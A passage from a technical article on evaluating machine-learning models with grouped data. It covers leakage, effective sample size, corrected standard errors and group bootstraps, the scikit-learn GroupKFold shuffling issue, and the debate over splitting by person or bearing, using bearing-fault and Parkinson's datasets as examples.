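| Faulty bearing, either end | 48 | 24 | 0 |
| Healthy bearing, fan end | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Healthy bearing, drive end | 0 | 12 | 24 |

This removes the shared healthy bearing, but it may make the test too hard. In training, half of the fan-end signals are healthy and every drive-end signal is faulty. A model that can tell the two ends apart could learn to call every drive-end signal faulty, and would then be wrong about every healthy signal in the test. Swapping the ends causes the same problem in reverse. The healthy signals also still come from only one bearing in training and one in the test.

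Using a separate yes-or-no label for each fault type reduces the dependence on healthy data. In the 15-bearing example, an inner-race fault is labelled [1, 0] and an outer-race fault [0, 1], so a bearing with both would be [1, 1], with no extra class. More importantly for CWRU, a bearing with an outer-race fault is also an example of "no inner-race fault". In the test set above, the inner-race detector has to rank eight signals with an inner-race fault above 28 without one. Of those 28, 16 come from bearings with other faults, so most of the detector's AUROC does not depend on the healthy bearing.

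Even with these labels, the dataset has only one healthy bearing. To measure how often a model raises a false alarm on healthy machines, a researcher needs a dataset with more healthy bearings, such as Paderborn or Ottawa.

### What to report

"We used five-fold cross-validation" fits almost every split described here, good or bad. Baygin and colleagues and Vieira and colleagues both ask for much more detail. For a reader to judge whether a score applies to new units, a paper should give:

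- what is new in the test, such as a load, a recording or a bearing
- what counts as a unit, and where the identifiers come from
- the number of units and samples of each class in training and test
- the identifiers of the units in every fold
- the data used to fit the scaling, feature selection and other steps
- the settings tried, and the splits used to choose between them
- any overlap that remains, such as a shared healthy bearing

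The list of identifiers is short and helps the most, because anyone can check it for overlap without running the code. *When Labels Are Scarce* gives fixed lists of the bearings used in its Paderborn tests. It also reserves four bearings for a final confirmation, and its program rejects them before it indexes any signals. Knap and colleagues hold out the same four bearings, so the two works could in principle be compared on them. However, a fixed test set becomes less useful with repeated use. If many teams choose their methods by the score on these four bearings, the best published score will partly reflect luck.

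A paper should also state how it averages its results when units contribute different amounts of data. Suppose a model labels all 80 segments of one bearing correctly and all 20 segments of another wrongly. Its accuracy is 80% over segments but 50% over bearings. Baygin and colleagues accept either average if the paper states which one it uses, and they also recommend reporting the result for each unit.

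## What a score means when there are few units

A grouped split tests a model on new units, but it doesn't add units to the dataset. Suppose each of Paderborn's six healthy bearings is tested with a model trained without that bearing, and none of their 480 recordings raises a false alarm. If these were 480 independent tests, an engineer could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.6%. But if the model gives the same result for every recording of a bearing, she has only six independent tests. A model that raises false alarms on 39% of healthy bearings would pass all six about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, she would need to test 59 healthy bearings and get no false alarms.

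### How many samples 240 segments are worth

Most datasets fall between these two extremes. In the main Ottawa evaluation by Vieira and colleagues, each test set has three recordings from each of eight bearings. Each recording is cut into ten one-second segments, which makes 240 segments from 24 recordings.

Score each segment 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of these results. The *within-unit correlation* $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two segments of the same cluster, here a recording. If $\rho$ is 0, a mistake on one segment makes a mistake on the next no more likely. If $\rho$ is 1, the model gets all segments of a recording right or all of them wrong. For $n$ segments in clusters of $m$, the variance of the accuracy is

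$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar z) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big],$$

because each result varies together with the $m-1$ others in its cluster. With independent segments the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise accuracy, is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With an assumed $\rho$ of 0.9, the Ottawa test set is equivalent to $240/(1+9\times0.9)$, or about 26 independent samples. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is then 5.8 points, compared with 1.9 points for 240 independent segments. Cutting each recording into 100 overlapping segments, for a total of 2,400, would increase the equivalent number of independent samples only from 26.4 to 26.6 at the same $\rho$.

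The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, but a high value is plausible. Vieira and colleagues observe that segments of the same signal get very similar scores, which makes their ROC curves rise in steps.

The formula holds if all clusters are the same size, every pair within a cluster has the same correlation and different clusters are independent. The last condition fails here because three recordings come from each bearing. If segments from different recordings of a bearing had a correlation of 0.3, the test set would be equivalent to only $240/(1+9\times0.9+20\times0.3)$, or about 16, independent samples. The correlation between recordings could also be negative, for example if a model calls everything from one bearing faulty, which is right for the bearing's two faulty recordings and wrong for its healthy one.

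The formula applies to averages such as accuracy but not to the AUROC, which can be even more sensitive to a few signals. Only four of the 24 Ottawa test signals have an inner-race fault, and they come from two bearings. If a model ranks three of them above all the other signals and the fourth below them all, its AUROC for that fault is 75%.

### Scores on new bearings

For each dataset, Vieira and colleagues averaged the macro AUROC over 100 splits by bearing. The table gives the average and standard deviation in percent. The random forest and the support vector machine, which separates classes with the boundary that has the widest margin, use hand-made features.

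| Method | Ottawa | Paderborn | CWRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDCNN, time | 90.7 ± 5.4 | 59.5 ± 14.1 | 63.2 ± 10.2 |
| WDCNN, frequency | **93.1 ± 4.3** | 61.9 ± 13.7 | 70.9 ± 9.0 |
| WDCNN, envelope | 89.6 ± 5.3 | **80.2 ± 14.5** | 74.5 ± 9.4 |
| Random forest | 85.6 ± 4.7 | 69.7 ± 15.7 | **84.4 ± 9.3** |
| Support vector machine | 81.3 ± 8.6 | 64.4 ± 15.8 | 76.4 ± 9.9 |

(Another version of the paper gives 79.6 for the best Paderborn score and 85.1 for the best CWRU score.)

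The Ottawa average obscures the best network's weakness on cage faults. Its AUROC is above 96.7% for inner-race, outer-race and ball faults but only 80.8% for cage faults. Detecting 90% of the faults of each type would cause false alarms on 7% to 9% of the samples without that fault for the first three types, and on 46% for cage faults.

### More bearings in training

Having few units also limits what a model can learn. To measure this on Ottawa, Vieira and colleagues trained the network on one, two, three or four of the five bearings with each fault type, for a total of 4, 8, 12 or 16 bearings. They adjusted the number of training steps so that every network processed about the same number of samples. The average score on new bearings rose with the number of training bearings.

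The score also rose steadily with more bearings on Paderborn, where they used the envelope input. For CWRU, they trained a random forest on either a third or two thirds of the faulty bearings, and cut more overlapping segments from the smaller set to equalise the number of samples. The score was again higher with more bearings, but two settings are weak evidence of a trend.

The Ottawa experiment does not quite isolate the effect of the number of bearings, because the amount of distinct signal grew with it. The training samples came from two minutes of recordings with four bearings and from eight minutes with 16. More minutes from the same four bearings would probably have added little, since segments of a recording are so alike, but nobody tested this.

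Adding a bearing to the training set removes it from the test set. With 16 of the 20 bearings in training, only four are left for testing, one per fault type, so each score depends heavily on which four they are.

Vieira and colleagues attribute Paderborn's low scores to a lack of variety among its bearings. They rule out insufficient network capacity because the network fits the training data almost perfectly. But the number of bearings can't be the whole explanation, because the Paderborn networks train on 11 bearings and the Ottawa networks on 12.

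The number of different combinations of bearing and fault stage in the faulty training data matches the best scores better. It is 24 for Ottawa, 12 for CWRU and 7 for Paderborn, and the best scores fall in the same order. But the three datasets also differ in many other ways. Ottawa's score may also be higher because the bearing model and load coincide with some of its fault types.

### Why the spread over 100 splits is not a standard error

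The standard deviations in the table show how much the score changes from one split to another. If the 100 scores were independent, dividing by $\sqrt{100}$ would give the standard error of their average. This would be 0.4 points for the best Ottawa score, 1.4 for Paderborn and 0.9 for CWRU, but these values are far too small.

The scores are not independent, because the splits reuse the same bearings. Vieira and colleagues call the splits "disjoint", meaning only that no split occurs twice. Two random Ottawa splits share on average 60% of their training bearings and 40% of their test bearings. A researcher could run all 10,000 possible splits and report a standard error of 0.04 points, but the scores would still come from only 20 bearings.

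The undivided standard deviation isn't a standard error either. It describes how much the score from a single split varies, and an average over many splits varies less. It also doesn't show how the score would change with 20 different bearings, a distinction that Baygin and colleagues also make.

Dietterich (1998) found that a paired t-test on several random train–test splits often detects a difference between two learning methods when none exists, and concluded that nobody should use the test. *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio) traces such errors to tests that ignore the variation due to the choice of training set.

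Their correction starts from $J$ scores that all have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $r$ with one another. The true variance of their average, and the expected value of the sample variance $S^2$ that a researcher would calculate from the scores, are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{J}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[S^2]=\sigma^2(1-r).$$

More splits shrink only the second part of the variance. The part $\sigma^2 r$ remains however many splits the researcher runs. Since the scores from one dataset do not reveal $r$, the correction sets it to the share of the data in the test set, $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{test}}+n_{\text{train}})$. Dividing the first expression by the second then gives

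$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)\approx S^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right).$$

The table applies this to the best score on each dataset, counting bearings (only the faulty ones for CWRU).

| Dataset | Best score | Test and training bearings | Standard error if splits were independent | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 93.1 | 8 and 12 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
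| Paderborn | 80.2 | 6 and 11 | 1.4 | 10.8 |
| CWRU | 84.4 | 6 and 12 | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The range within two standard errors of the Paderborn score runs from about 59 to above 100, so the method could be nearly useless or nearly perfect on new bearings of this kind. These figures are rough because the true correlation between splits depends on the model and the data as well as on the sizes of the two sets.

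The correction can't fix a random split, because it would only produce a narrow interval around the wrong quantity. In the Parkinson's severity data of Datta and Miranda Soberanis, the standard deviation of $R^2$ was 0.006 under the random split and 0.085 under the grouped split.

### Resampling whole units

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the existing one, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. For the Parkinson's voice recordings, Datta and Miranda Soberanis first collected a prediction for every recording under both splits, each from a model that had not trained on that recording. They then drew people at random, took all the recordings of each person drawn, and recalculated the difference between the two AUROCs. After 2,000 repetitions, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.200 ran from 0.087 to 0.330.

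Drawing recordings instead of people would treat the 195 recordings as independent and make the interval too narrow. The data include so few healthy people that a typical draw of 32 people contains only about five different healthy people, some of them more than once.

This bootstrap does not retrain the models, so it leaves out the variation from training on different people. Alve measured how much such omissions matter, using simulated data in which the features had no relation to the label. Each person contributed 8 to 30 windows, and a logistic classifier produced scores under a grouped split. The table gives the share of simulations in which each method wrongly found an effect; this share should be 5%.

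| Method | 20 people | 40 people | 80 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance test on windows | 70.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap of windows | 67.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap of people | 15.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Shuffling labels between people and retraining | 10.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

All four methods used the same grouped splits and the same classifier, so leakage did not cause the false positives. The first two methods fail because they count windows, and adding people does not help.

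The effective sample size accounts for most of their error. The standard deviation was 1.0 between people and 0.6 between windows from the same person, so $\rho$ is $1/(1+0.36)$, or 0.74. With 19 windows per person, the variance is about 14 times what it would be if the windows were independent, and the standard error is about 3.8 times as large. A test that assumes independence would therefore find a false effect about 60% of the time. The formula leaves out the variation from training, which may explain the rest of the error.

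Resampling people removes most of the false positives but still leaves two to three times as many as intended. The interval of Datta and Miranda Soberanis may therefore be somewhat too narrow, though its lower end is well above zero. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis does better because it repeats the training too. Its false positive rate with 20 people is 10.0%, which is compatible with the intended 5% because each rate comes from only 40 to 60 simulations.

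Shuffling controls error better than the bootstrap of people, but it is somewhat less able to detect real effects when there are few people. With the larger of two simulated effects and 20 people, shuffling detected the effect 25% of the time and the bootstrap 37.5%. With 40 people both detected it 52% of the time, and with 80 people shuffling detected it 92.5% of the time and the bootstrap 95%.

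### Pooled and per-fold AUROC

How a researcher combines the folds also affects the uncertainty of the score. In a fold of the Parkinson's voice data with only one healthy person, the AUROC depends entirely on where that person's six or seven recordings rank. Datta and Miranda Soberanis therefore prefer to pool the predictions from all folds, and report the average per-fold score beside the pooled score. Each row of the table gives the random-split score minus the grouped-split score.

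| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, AUROC, pooled | 0.200 | 0.087 to 0.330 |
| Voice, AUROC, average of folds | 0.175 | −0.021 to 0.371 |
| Severity, $R^2$, pooled | 0.171 | 0.138 to 0.225 |
| Severity, $R^2$, average of folds | 0.365 | −0.014 to 0.743 |

The intervals for the fold averages are much wider than the pooled intervals and include zero, partly because they were computed by a different method. The pooled intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples people, while the fold-average intervals come from a t-test with the Nadeau–Bengio correction, which allows for differences in training. For the voice data, this t-test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.039. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

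Pooling has its own weakness, since it compares scores from different models as if they were on one scale. Alve checked this on wrist-movement data from 55 people, 23 of them with depression. He replaced each person's score with its rank within the fold, which removes differences in scale between the models, and then pooled the ranks. The AUROC stayed at 0.928. This check works best when the folds have a similar mix of classes. In a fold made up mostly of patients, some patients must get low ranks however high their scores are.

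The AUROC of 0.928 also depends on scoring people rather than individual windows. Alve averaged each person's window scores, then ranked people by those averages. Ranking the 788 windows directly gave an AUROC of 0.830.

### Reshuffled rows, identical folds

Repeating grouped cross-validation with different folds at least shows how much the score depends on how the units are divided. Researchers commonly do this by shuffling the rows of the dataset and splitting again, but Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that shuffling doesn't change the folds made by scikit-learn's `GroupKFold`. They shuffled the rows of the voice data ten times in version 1.6 and got the same people in the same folds each time. A researcher who didn't check the folds could report a tiny spread in scores from ten repeats that all used the same partition.

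The cause is in *_split.py*, the source file for scikit-learn version 1.8. By default, the function sorts the units by number of samples and puts each one, largest first, into the fold with the fewest samples so far, so the order of the rows doesn't affect the folds.

Ties between units with equally many samples were also a problem, because their order could differ between computers. The voice data has many ties because nearly everyone has six or seven recordings. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that the AUROC for a single partition ranged from 0.76 to 0.81 depending only on the order of the ties.

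The current release partly fixes this. According to scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), `GroupKFold` now uses a stable sort, which makes the folds consistent across runs. But the folds are still one arbitrary partition out of many, and shuffling the rows does not change them. Renaming the units can change the folds, because the code lists the units in order of their identifiers before sorting them by size.

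To get different partitions, the researcher has to shuffle the units. scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* page lists an option for this, available since version 1.6 but off by default:

```
for seed in range(10):
    splitter = GroupKFold(n_splits=5, shuffle=True, random_state=seed)
```

The seed has to change with each repeat, because a fixed seed gives the same folds again. With shuffling on, the function puts nearly equal numbers of units in each fold, regardless of how many samples each unit has. It also ignores the classes, so Datta and Miranda Soberanis used the stratified version with shuffling, which gave ten different partitions. They recommend checking that the partitions differ, which can be done by comparing the lists of units in each fold.

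Different partitions can give very different scores. Alve repeated the wrist-movement analysis with 23 partitions, and the highest AUROC was 0.095 above the lowest. In a second dataset, with phone data from 38 students, seven of whom had symptoms of depression, the AUROC ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82 over only six partitions. The phone dataset has more windows than the wrist-movement dataset (1,938 against 788), but fewer people and far fewer positive cases. For the partition Alve reports, the AUROC is 0.636, with a 95% interval from 0.388 to 0.858.

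## Whether a grouped split estimates the right thing

Corrected standard errors and bootstraps are useful only if a grouped split estimates the right quantity. In 2017, the journal *GigaScience* published a debate about whether it does. Alongside the paper by Saeb and colleagues, it printed comments by two of the paper's reviewers, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb and colleagues.

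### Little's case against grouping

Little starts from a statistical model called an i.i.d. mixture. Take a study of $K$ people. To produce one recording, the model picks person $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, then draws the features $x$ and the label $y$ from that person's own distribution $p_k$. Every recording then comes from

$$p(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,p_k(x,y).$$

Each recording is an independent draw from the same $p$, even though one person's recordings resemble each other. A random split therefore gives training and test sets with the same distribution, as the standard theory of cross-validation requires. The distributions differ under a split by person. If person 7 is the test set, the test recordings come from $p_7$ and the training recordings come from a mixture of the other people's distributions.

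To support this, Little uses recordings from Parkinson's patients who tested their voices at home. For one voice feature, each patient's values had a significantly different distribution from everyone else's. Within a patient, however, successive recordings were almost uncorrelated, with an average absolute correlation of 0.06. Little concludes that the recordings are effectively independent, which would remove the main reason for grouping.

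A model may also *underfit* when a person is missing from training. If part of the pattern linking voice to disease occurs only in that person, the model cannot learn it. A low score under a grouped split could then come from missing training data, and the gap between the splits would not show that the random split was too optimistic.

Little accepts that models can learn to recognise people, but he sees this as a confound in the data that researchers should find and fix, and argues that changing the split can't fix it. He suggests trying both splits and treating an unexpected gap between the scores as a warning. He also worries that a grouped split could give false confidence. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can use signs of age to tell them apart, and its grouped score will look sound although it has learned nothing about the disease.

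### The reply, and Varoquaux's two averages

Saeb and colleagues answer that a diagnostic model will be used on new patients, so the test set should contain only people who are not in the training data. They point out that in a small study with a random split, a model could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. Their defence of grouping requires that the study recruit people at random from the population where doctors will use the model.

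Underfitting can make a grouped score too low, but they note that the score can also be too high, because the developers have usually seen everyone's data while choosing the model's settings. They recommend setting test data aside from the beginning, or repeating the study with a preregistered plan.

Varoquaux argues that the intended use should determine the split. He writes the quantity that cross-validation tries to estimate as

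$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,X)}\big[\,\mathcal{E}\big(y,\hat f_{\text{train}}(X)\big)\big]\Big].$$

Here $X$ stands for the features, $y$ for the true labels, and $\hat f_{\text{train}}$ for the model fitted to a particular training set. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the model's prediction error. The inner expectation $\mathbb{E}_{(y,X)}$ averages this error over new data, and the outer one, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}$, averages it over the training sets that researchers might have collected.

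He then adds a variable $Z$ for anything else that affects the relation between features and labels, such as which person a recording comes from. The labels follow $y=f(X,Z)+e$, where $e$ is noise. Varoquaux describes two ways to treat $Z$, which one can write as

$$\text{new person:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\,\mathbb{E}_{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,X)\mid Z}\,[\mathcal{E}], \qquad\quad \text{known person:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}\mid Z=z}\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,X)\mid Z=z}\,[\mathcal{E}].$$

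For a new person, $\mathbb{E}_Z$ averages over everyone who might come to the clinic, so all of a person's data must be on one side of the split. For a known person, $z$ is fixed and there is no average over people. The training set then contains earlier data from $z$, and the test set contains other data from $z$.

$Z$ can have several parts, some new and some known. For example, a factory may fit a new bearing to a machine already in the training data. The table gives the split for several uses.

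| Use of the model | Already in the training data | New in use | Split by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose new patients at the same clinic | Clinic | Person | Person |
| Diagnose patients at other clinics | – | Person and clinic | Clinic |
| Follow a patient over time | Clinic and person | Later dates | Time |
| Diagnose a new bearing in the same machine | Machine | Bearing | Bearing |
| Diagnose bearings in other machines | – | Bearing and machine | Machine |
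| Watch one bearing as it wears | Machine and bearing | Later dates | Time |

### The same people, or people like them

Little's argument holds if future recordings come from the same $K$ people in the same proportions. Those recordings are then further draws from $p$, and a random split correctly estimates the error on them. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* cites Little's comments as an earlier discussion of this principle and generalizes it in a theorem. Hornung and colleagues also recommend a random split when the new samples will come from groups in the training data.

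A doctor diagnoses a new person, $K+1$, whose distribution is not in the sum. For that purpose the $K$ people are themselves a sample, and Little's model does not include the step of sampling them. His argument therefore does not establish how accurate a diagnosis would be for a new patient.

The low correlation between successive recordings does not change this. In the simulation by Saeb and colleagues, each record adds fresh noise to a person's constant signature, so successive records are uncorrelated around that person's average. But suppose the signature has a strength of $b=2$ and the noise a strength of $c=1$. Across people with the same diagnosis, two records from one person then have a correlation of

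$$\frac{b^2}{b^2+c^2}=\frac{4}{5}=0.8.$$

Little's check would find no dependence in these data, even though the simulation includes a lot of it. The check detects drift around each person's own average, so it misses differences between people's averages, which a model can use to tell people apart.

Each patient's data are distributed differently from the others', and a new patient's data will differ from the training data too, so a fair test should include that difference. It would bias the result only if the people in the study differed from one another more, or less, than future patients will differ from them. A more practical problem, according to *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, is that leaving out whole groups can give a biased estimate when the groups have very different sizes.

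### How much underfitting matters

Chaibub Neto and colleagues saw signs of underfitting in their grouped analyses of smartphone data and expect more participants to reduce it. But underfitting cannot fully explain the gap between random and grouped scores. Under a random split, classifiers scored far above chance even when shuffled labels left no disease to detect. In bearing tests, the same trained networks did much better on known bearings than on new ones.

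The estimate can also still be accurate when the model underfits. If a model trained on 30 people misses a pattern because none of them has it, the model will miss that pattern in the clinic too. The grouped score is too pessimistic only if the final model will train on more people, and holding out fewer people at a time reduces that error.

Some researchers report the random-split and grouped-split scores as a range. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of survival in 24 minipigs with three samples each, calls this the current best practice, arguing that a random split overestimates performance and a grouped split underestimates it. Performance on new animals is probably much closer to the grouped score. Each grouped model trained on 22 of the 24 animals, so it missed little of the variety in the data, whereas a random split can put samples from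 every test animal into the training set. The range is also not a confidence interval, since both scores depend on the same 24 animals.

Another option is to use a random split and then correct the score. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* derives a correction for models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. This includes ordinary linear regression but not random forests or neural networks. Let $h_{kj}$ be the weight of training label $y_j$ in the prediction for sample $k$. If the future units are unrelated to the training units, the amount to add to the mean squared error from leave-one-out cross-validation is

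$$w=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j\ne k}h_{kj}\operatorname{Cov}(y_k,y_j).$$

Suppose 42 people have 140 samples each, and each person's labels share a random offset with variance $\sigma_b^2$. A model that predicts the average of the other labels gives very little weight to the test person's other samples, so the correction is about $0.05\,\sigma_b^2$. A model that copies the label of another sample from the same person gives that label a weight of 1, so the correction is $2\sigma_b^2$.

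This approach avoids removing all of a person's data from training, which addresses Little's concern about underfitting. But the researcher has to estimate the covariances, and the formula assumes that the features of a known unit are no closer to the training data than those of a new one. That assumption is doubtful for bearings, so a grouped split is safer for them.

### Little's own example

Little used the same home telemonitoring voice recordings on which Datta and Miranda Soberanis found no skill at predicting severity for new patients. A random split had suggested a weak ability, so its result was wrong for new patients on the dataset that Little chose to show that grouping is unnecessary.

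The result leaves open whether a model can predict severity from a new patient's voice. The models in the grouped test trained on only about 34 people, and a model trained on several hundred might learn patterns that hold for new patients. The data also can't be used to measure how well a model tells patients from healthy people, because all 42 participants have Parkinson's disease.

It also doesn't show that the recordings are useless for patients already in the data. Telemonitoring is meant to follow the same person for months, and a doctor would normally have earlier recordings and severity scores for that person. Datta and Miranda Soberanis did not test this use, which would require training on each patient's earlier recordings and testing on later ones. The random split can't substitute for that test, because its training data included recordings made after the test recordings.

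### Removing the signature from the data

Little's advice to fix the confound works better for some data than for others. An obvious method is to subtract each person's average from that person's features. In the simulation by Saeb and colleagues, this removes the signature, but it also removes the disease effect, because both are constant for each person. Subtraction can't separate the two when each person has only one label. The Paderborn data have the same problem, because each bearing has only one label.

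The method can work when labels vary within a person. Ann's phone gave 1.0 for walking and 1.4 for climbing stairs, and Ben's gave 1.5 and 1.9. Subtracting their averages, 1.2 and 1.7, leaves −0.2 for walking and 0.2 for climbing for both of them, and a nearest-neighbour classifier trained only on Ann gets all of Ben's activities right. The method needs some unlabelled data from Ben first. If Ben had only walked so far, his average would be 1.5 and his walking would come out as 0, halfway between the two activities.

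A grouped split is still the right test here because it shows whether removing the signature has helped with new people, whereas a random split would give 100% before and after.

### Models tuned to one patient or machine

Training and testing on data from the same person is legitimate if the finished model will also have data from the people it makes predictions about. In this case, Saeb and colleagues recommend splitting by time, so that the model trains on each person's earlier data and is tested on their later data.

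A random split can let a model use a patient's later scores to predict earlier ones. Suppose a patient's severity score rises by two points a month, and a researcher holds out the month 3 score, which is 26. The training set still contains the scores for months 2 and 4, which are 24 and 28, and their average is exactly right. A doctor in month 3 does not have the month 4 score. Repeating the last known score would give 24, an error of two points.

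Hornung and colleagues recommend a random split for known groups, but they explicitly exclude data collected repeatedly over time, so their advice doesn't contradict this. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* states the condition more exactly. A random split is unbiased for a known person if the new measurement falls at a random time within the same period as the others. It can therefore test a model that fills gaps in a patient's past record. Neither the paper's theorem nor its correction covers predictions beyond the end of the record.

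For a machine with a year of data, an engineer could train on January to June and test on July, then train on January to July and test on August, and so on. The time gap between the training and test data should match the gap the model will face in use. Training on the first three seconds of a four-second recording and testing on the last gives little evidence of how well a model will work next month.

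*Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* notes that the intervals between measurements in medical records are irregular and differ between people. If a researcher holds out the last fifth of each person's records, those records may cover a week for one person and three years for another, so a cut-off based on elapsed time is easier to interpret.

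A split by time can also give a high score simply because someone with a chronic disease will still have it at the next visit, so a model that identifies the person can repeat the old diagnosis. Researchers should therefore compare the model with a rule that repeats each person's last known label or score. If the model does no better than that rule, the new measurements haven't improved its predictions.

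Machine monitors often have no example of a fault in the bearing they monitor, though they may have months of data from when it was healthy, so they have to be trained on faults in other bearings. A suitable test would train on the test bearing's early, healthy recordings and the complete histories of other bearings, and hold out the test bearing's later recordings.

The Ottawa dataset allows a small version of this test because it includes a recording of every bearing while it was still healthy. The engineer could also measure how far each later recording departs from the healthy one. This would remove much of the bearing's signature but keep the fault, which is absent from the healthy recording. A real monitor could do the same, so the test would not give the model an unfair advantage.

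### Confounds that remain after grouping

A grouped split prevents a model from scoring higher by recognising a particular unit. The model can still use differences between the classes that are the same in the training and test sets. Age, Little's example, is one such difference. Suppose the patients in a study average 70 years and the healthy people 62, with a standard deviation of eight years in each group. Age alone then gives an AUROC of about 0.76. A model that can estimate age from the voice could approach this score on new people without detecting any disease.

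The score would be correct for new people recruited in the same way, but misleading in a clinic where people with and without the disease are about the same age. The error comes from how the study recruited people, so it will be present however the data are split.

Researchers can deal with a known difference between groups by matching the groups on it, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did for age. They also developed a separate permutation test for confounders such as age and gender, because their test for recognition of individuals does not cover these.

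Matching only the test set is sometimes better. Varoquaux describes work by Liem and colleagues, who predicted people's age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, and movement alters the images, so the team tested its predictions on a subset of people in whom age and movement were uncorrelated. Varoquaux warns against restricting the training data to people who move equally little, because that would leave fewer people to learn from and the model would work only on scans with the same amount of movement.

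A confound can also come from how a study was organised. Datta and Miranda Soberanis examined a public dataset of gene activity in blood samples from 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without. Each person gave one sample, so no person could be in both the training and test sets. But codes in the file names suggested that the study had recruited people in two waves, one with 18 patients and 18 healthy people and the other with 22 patients and one healthy person.

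Calling everyone in the second wave ill gives an AUROC of 0.75 for the disease. Any difference between the waves, such as how a laboratory handled the samples, could therefore help a model predict who is ill, even if that difference had nothing to do with the disease.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis tested whether the blood data differed between the waves by training a model to predict the wave among patients only, so that differences in disease status could not affect the result. The AUROC was 0.906, which shows that the two waves differed measurably. They then tested diagnosis within the balanced wave alone and got an AUROC of 0.838, almost the same as the 0.844 for all 59 people. So the waves probably do not explain most of the diagnostic score, although with 36 people the 95% interval runs from 0.626 to 1.

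The patients-only check is also useful for bearings. If an engineer suspects that the recording date or the sensor affects the result, she can try to predict the date or the sensor from healthy bearings alone.

Vieira and colleagues give a similar warning about bearing data. If every recording of a faulty bearing contains some electrical or mechanical interference that is missing from the recordings of healthy bearings, a model can detect the interference instead of the fault. It will do equally well on held-out bearings from the same dataset, so a grouped split won't reveal the problem.

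The sampling rates in the CWRU data could create such a difference. The recordings with two healthy bearings exist only at 48 kHz, while most of those with a faulty bearing are at 12 kHz, so a researcher who uses them together has to convert the healthy ones to the lower rate. Conversion normally filters out the highest frequencies, and the filter may leave a trace that appears only in the healthy class. Vieira and colleagues avoid this in their main evaluation by leaving out the recordings with two healthy bearings.

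### Holding out whole clinics or test benches

A split by person or bearing still leaves the same clinic or test bench in both the training and test sets. This split is appropriate if the model will only be used there. A factory that trains a model on one type of machine and uses it on those same machines needs to know how it handles new bearings, and holding out a machine would make the test harder than the model's actual use.

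If the model is meant for use in other places, the test should hold out whole clinics or benches. Varoquaux reports doing this with Abraham and colleagues in an autism study of brain images from several sites. They left out one or more full sites at a time to test whether the patterns they found would carry over to a new site.

For bearings, Vieira and colleagues describe testing on a separate bench as another way to eliminate leakage completely. But a new bench often has different bearings, sensors and background vibration, and a model may need special methods to handle them. Only a few studies have tested on a separate bench. Many others that test on a new "domain" change only the load or speed. Vieira and colleagues train and test on one bench at a time, so their scores on new bearings apply to that bench and could be much too high for a different machine.

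Holding out sites can also change which method looks best. Hornung and colleagues cite Bernau and colleagues (2014), who trained models on one study at a time and tested them on all the others. They found that the ranking of the methods could depend on whether the test data came from the same study or a new one.

The number of sites limits what such a test can show, just as the number of bearings limits a test on new bearings. CWRU, Paderborn and Ottawa provide only three benches between them. An engineer could test on each bench in turn after training on the other two, using the fault types they share, but good results on all three would still be weak evidence about a fourth. She can report each bench's result separately and limit the claim to similar machines.

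Sites are also hard to hold out when they contain different mixes of classes. If someone held out the second wave of the blood study, the test set would have 22 patients and one healthy person, and the AUROC would depend on where that one person ranked. Testing within the balanced wave gives a more reliable estimate, but only for people recruited in that wave. If patients are older than healthy people at every clinic, holding out a clinic leaves that difference in place, so the researcher still has to match the groups by age.
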